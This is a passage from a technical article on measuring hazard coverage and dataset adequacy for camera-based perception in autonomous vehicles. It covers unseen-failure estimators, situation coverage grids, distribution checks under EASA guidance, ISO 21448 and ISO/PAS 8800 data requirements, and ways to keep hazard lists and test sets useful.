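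The estimate assumes that the 500 failures are independent and that the next one will come from the same mix of conditions. It may no longer apply after a software update or a launch in a snowier region. Ten reports from one foggy morning provide much less evidence than ten independent failures. The estimate also leaves out failures that nobody notices or reports, so it can miss whole kinds of hazard, much as two analysts with the same training can.

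The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts the failures. If it puts every failure under "object missed", no cause occurs only once and the estimate is zero. If it records each failure down to the colour of the pedestrian's coat, almost every cause is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. The team should sort failures at the same level of detail as its hazard list and set that level before counting.

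A 2.4% chance refers to the next failure, not the next kilometre. If the fleet has one failure every 100,000 kilometres, a new kind would appear about once every 4.2 million kilometres. The estimate also doesn't give the number of unknown kinds. A rough lower bound for that, the Chao estimator, uses the causes seen once (f₁) and those seen twice (f₂):

unseen kinds ≥ f₁² / 2f₂

With 12 causes seen once and six seen twice, at least 12 more causes probably remain unseen. This estimate does not measure how dangerous they are.

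### Covering situations as well as hazards

A team can also define coverage by the situations in which a system has to work. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) does this for damaged or disturbed car cameras. It starts from an existing list of 30 causes of camera degradation, leaves out those that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, and gives each remaining cause two or three possible states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable for the software, or bad enough to impair detection.

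**Situation coverage** measures how many combinations of these states the team has considered. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort the causes into five groups and make a separate grid of combinations for each group.

| Group | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
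| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each row becomes a condition in a safety requirement. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions, even if the lens has a slight scratch.

The five grids have 252 rows in total, a manageable number because the groups stay separate. Combining every row of each grid with every row of the others would give about 81 million situations. A team that used only the 252 rows would test a scratched lens and low light separately but never together, even though a driver could easily meet both at night. The team could add a covering array across the groups to include such pairs.

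The grids suit gradual wear and recurring faults, but they currently leave out corner cases such as reflections that produce a ghost image of an object. CV-HAZOP contains a related hazard, entry 1105, in which reflections inside the lens copy objects to another part of the picture. The framework behind the grids covers only the camera, so a team would still need its list of scene hazards and algorithmic weaknesses. Shahbeigi and colleagues present the framework in a position paper with illustrative expert judgements, and they haven't yet tested a vision system with it.

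### Checking the distribution as well as the gaps

Under the guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) mentioned earlier, developers check both the distribution of their data and the combinations of parameters in it. Stefani and colleagues put the distribution check first because adding data to correct the distribution would also change which combinations are present. If either check fails, developers add data and start again.

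Two formulas measure the difference between the intended share p of each condition and its actual share q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

and the measure that the method uses as Cramér's V is

V = √(Σ (q − p)²/p)

Both are zero if the shares match exactly. The table compares Kuwajima and colleagues' example of intended shares for driving data with the shares in an invented test set.

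| Condition | Intended share | Share in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 70% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 20% |
| Rainy, day | 20% | 9% |
| Rainy, night | 10% | 1% |

All four conditions are present, so coverage is 100%, but the test set has only a tenth of the intended rainy night images. D is 0.29 and V is 0.63. On the scales Stefani and colleagues propose, D counts as a moderate mismatch and V as a failure.

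The two measures also disagreed on the height difference between two aircraft, the parameter from the earlier example. D was 1.04, which is a failure, while V was 0.17, which counts as good. They disagreed because D is more sensitive to intervals without data. Stefani and colleagues propose that a parameter should pass only if every interval contains data and both measures are acceptable.

The chi-squared test, an ordinary significance test, was not useful here. With 1.97 million rows of data, even tiny differences become significant, so the test rejected a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly. EASA sets no numerical limits for either measure, so the scales are only a proposal. The intended distributions in the case study were also assumptions, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that an unrealistic target may explain part of the failure.

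A hazard test set that matches the road distribution can contain too few examples of rare hazards to test them. If severe glare occurs in 0.5% of driving, a representative set of 1,000 images has only about five with glare. A set with 299 glare images would fail the distribution check. Adding images to cover missing combinations also changes the proportions. A team can avoid this conflict by keeping a representative set to estimate overall performance and a separate hazard set to find weaknesses.

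### What the standards require

ISO 21448 requires training and test data to approximate the real world well. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) states that neither ISO 21448 nor other current standards offer practical guidance on collecting such data. A team claiming compliance therefore has to choose and justify its own measures.

Sahu and Carlan propose that a test set is adequate only if it uncovers defects from every class that the engineers have identified as critical to safety. They add images in rounds, each aimed at one class, and check whether the system's score drops. A drop means the new images have exposed a weakness. One of their tools suggests combinations that the test set lacks, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and the engineers discard those that are too unlikely or too hard to obtain.

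A falling score shows that the new images are harder, but not that the test set is complete. The score also falls if the labels are wrong or if nobody could recognise the object. Sahu and Carlan accept that some inputs will remain untested and recommend a runtime monitor, which checks images during operation and blocks the output for unfamiliar ones. Failures that get past the monitor indicate how much risk remains and can be used to develop the next round of tests.

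ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI safety in road vehicles, has more detailed requirements for datasets. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe several of them:

- **Completeness:** the data cover the defined input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the car will drive at night.
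- **Representativeness:** the data reflect the conditions in which the system will operate.
- **Independence:** no information leaks from the training data into the test data.
- **Traceability:** the team can link each requirement for the data to the evidence that the data meet it.

Developers also have to maintain the dataset during operation. Hazard coverage provides evidence for only the part of the completeness requirement that concerns the listed scenarios and disturbances. It doesn't show that the data are representative or independent, so a team that reports only coverage has addressed a small part of the document's requirements.

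### Adding hazards from operation

A failure in use can show a gap in the hazard list as well as a fault in the system. The team investigating the failure should therefore look up its cause in the list and in the earlier test results.

| Finding | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard isn't on the list | The list was incomplete | Add an entry and look for related hazards |
| The hazard is on the list, but no test image shows it | The test set had a gap | Collect images |
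| The system failed the test for this hazard | The weakness was known before release | Review the decision to release |
| The system passed the test for this hazard | The test was too easy or too small | Add images that resemble the failure |

The failure behind the Waymo recall over the towed pickup could become the entry "a vehicle moves in a direction that doesn't match the way it faces". With a narrower entry, such as "pickup towed backwards", a system could learn that one case and still fail on similar ones. The test set could include a car on a trailer, a lorry reversing along a street and a broken-down car that people are pushing sideways into a parking space. Because the fault concerned predicted motion, the team needs videos, and the ground truth must include each vehicle's path.

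An analyst could have used the guide words to find this entry before the collisions. CV-HAZOP lists orientation as a parameter of objects, and combining it with "reverse" would probably have suggested a vehicle facing the wrong way, though not necessarily one under tow. After adding an entry from the field, a team should check which combination could have produced it and review the neighbouring combinations, where it may have overlooked other hazards for the same reason.

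The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system adds a different kind of entry, the software's late or missing warning of poor visibility. Glare was already a well-known visual hazard, so the crashes add little to that part of the list. To test the warning, a team can use videos in which glare gradually increases and measure how many seconds before a possible collision the warning appears. The team can do this before the regulator decides whether there is a defect.

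A team that sorts all its field failures in this way can measure the list's coverage directly. If 460 of 500 failures had causes that were on the list before the failures happened, the list covered 92% of them. This measure gives common hazards more weight than rare ones and, like the Good–Turing estimate, depends on failures that someone noticed and reported.

### Keeping the list and the test set useful

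Hazard lists grow, as CV-HAZOP has, so anyone reporting a coverage figure should give the version of the list they used. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger invited anyone to contribute improvements to CV-HAZOP, with the three of them moderating the changes. Moderation keeps out duplicates and vague entries, but the list then depends on a few people having time for it. A company that relies on a public list should keep its own dated copy and record its additions separately.

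Coverage falls when the list of hazards grows but the test set stays the same. If a test set contains 90 of 100 listed hazards and the team adds 20 that it doesn't contain, its coverage drops from 90% to 75%. A manager who sees only the percentage could mistake this for a loss of quality and discourage people from adding hazards. The team can prevent this by reporting coverage for both the old and new versions of the list.

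The test images lose value if developers train on them. Keeping the images and ground truth secret helps, but information can still leak. Abbaspour and colleagues mention that neighbouring frames of one video can end up in both training and test data, and that datasets can revisit the same places. When researchers split two well-known driving datasets by location, mapping software performed significantly worse. Teams can search for near-duplicates with perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar-looking pictures. They also need to compare locations and recording times, because two pictures of the same junction can have quite different hashes.

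Repeated use of a test set, even a secret one, inflates the best score. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of a system that each have a true pass rate of 80%, and the test set has 141 images. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 86% on average. Versions of the same system usually make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller. Limiting submissions reduces it further, and testing the final version on new images removes it.

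Training on listed hazards is desirable, because a car that has learned from many glare images should handle glare better. But it makes test results on those hazards a worse guide to how the system handles unlisted ones. Suppose a system fails on 20% of images with listed hazards and 20% of images with unlisted ones. After developers train it on the listed hazards, the first rate might fall to 5% while the second stays at 20%, and a test that covers only listed hazards would show just the improvement.

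WildDash 2 may show a similar effect on a smaller scale. The losses from most hazards shrank after the network trained on WildDash 2 images, but the benchmark images come from the same collection, so part of the improvement could come from familiarity with that collection rather than a general ability to handle fog or darkness.

A team can test how well a system handles hazards its developers didn't know about by withholding some hazards from them. An independent tester might choose ten entries at random from a list of 100 and keep their descriptions and images secret. If the system fails on 5% of images with known hazards and 18% of images with withheld ones, training has improved it mainly on the known hazards. The tester has to reveal any dangerous failure so that developers can fix it, and must then replace that entry with a new one.
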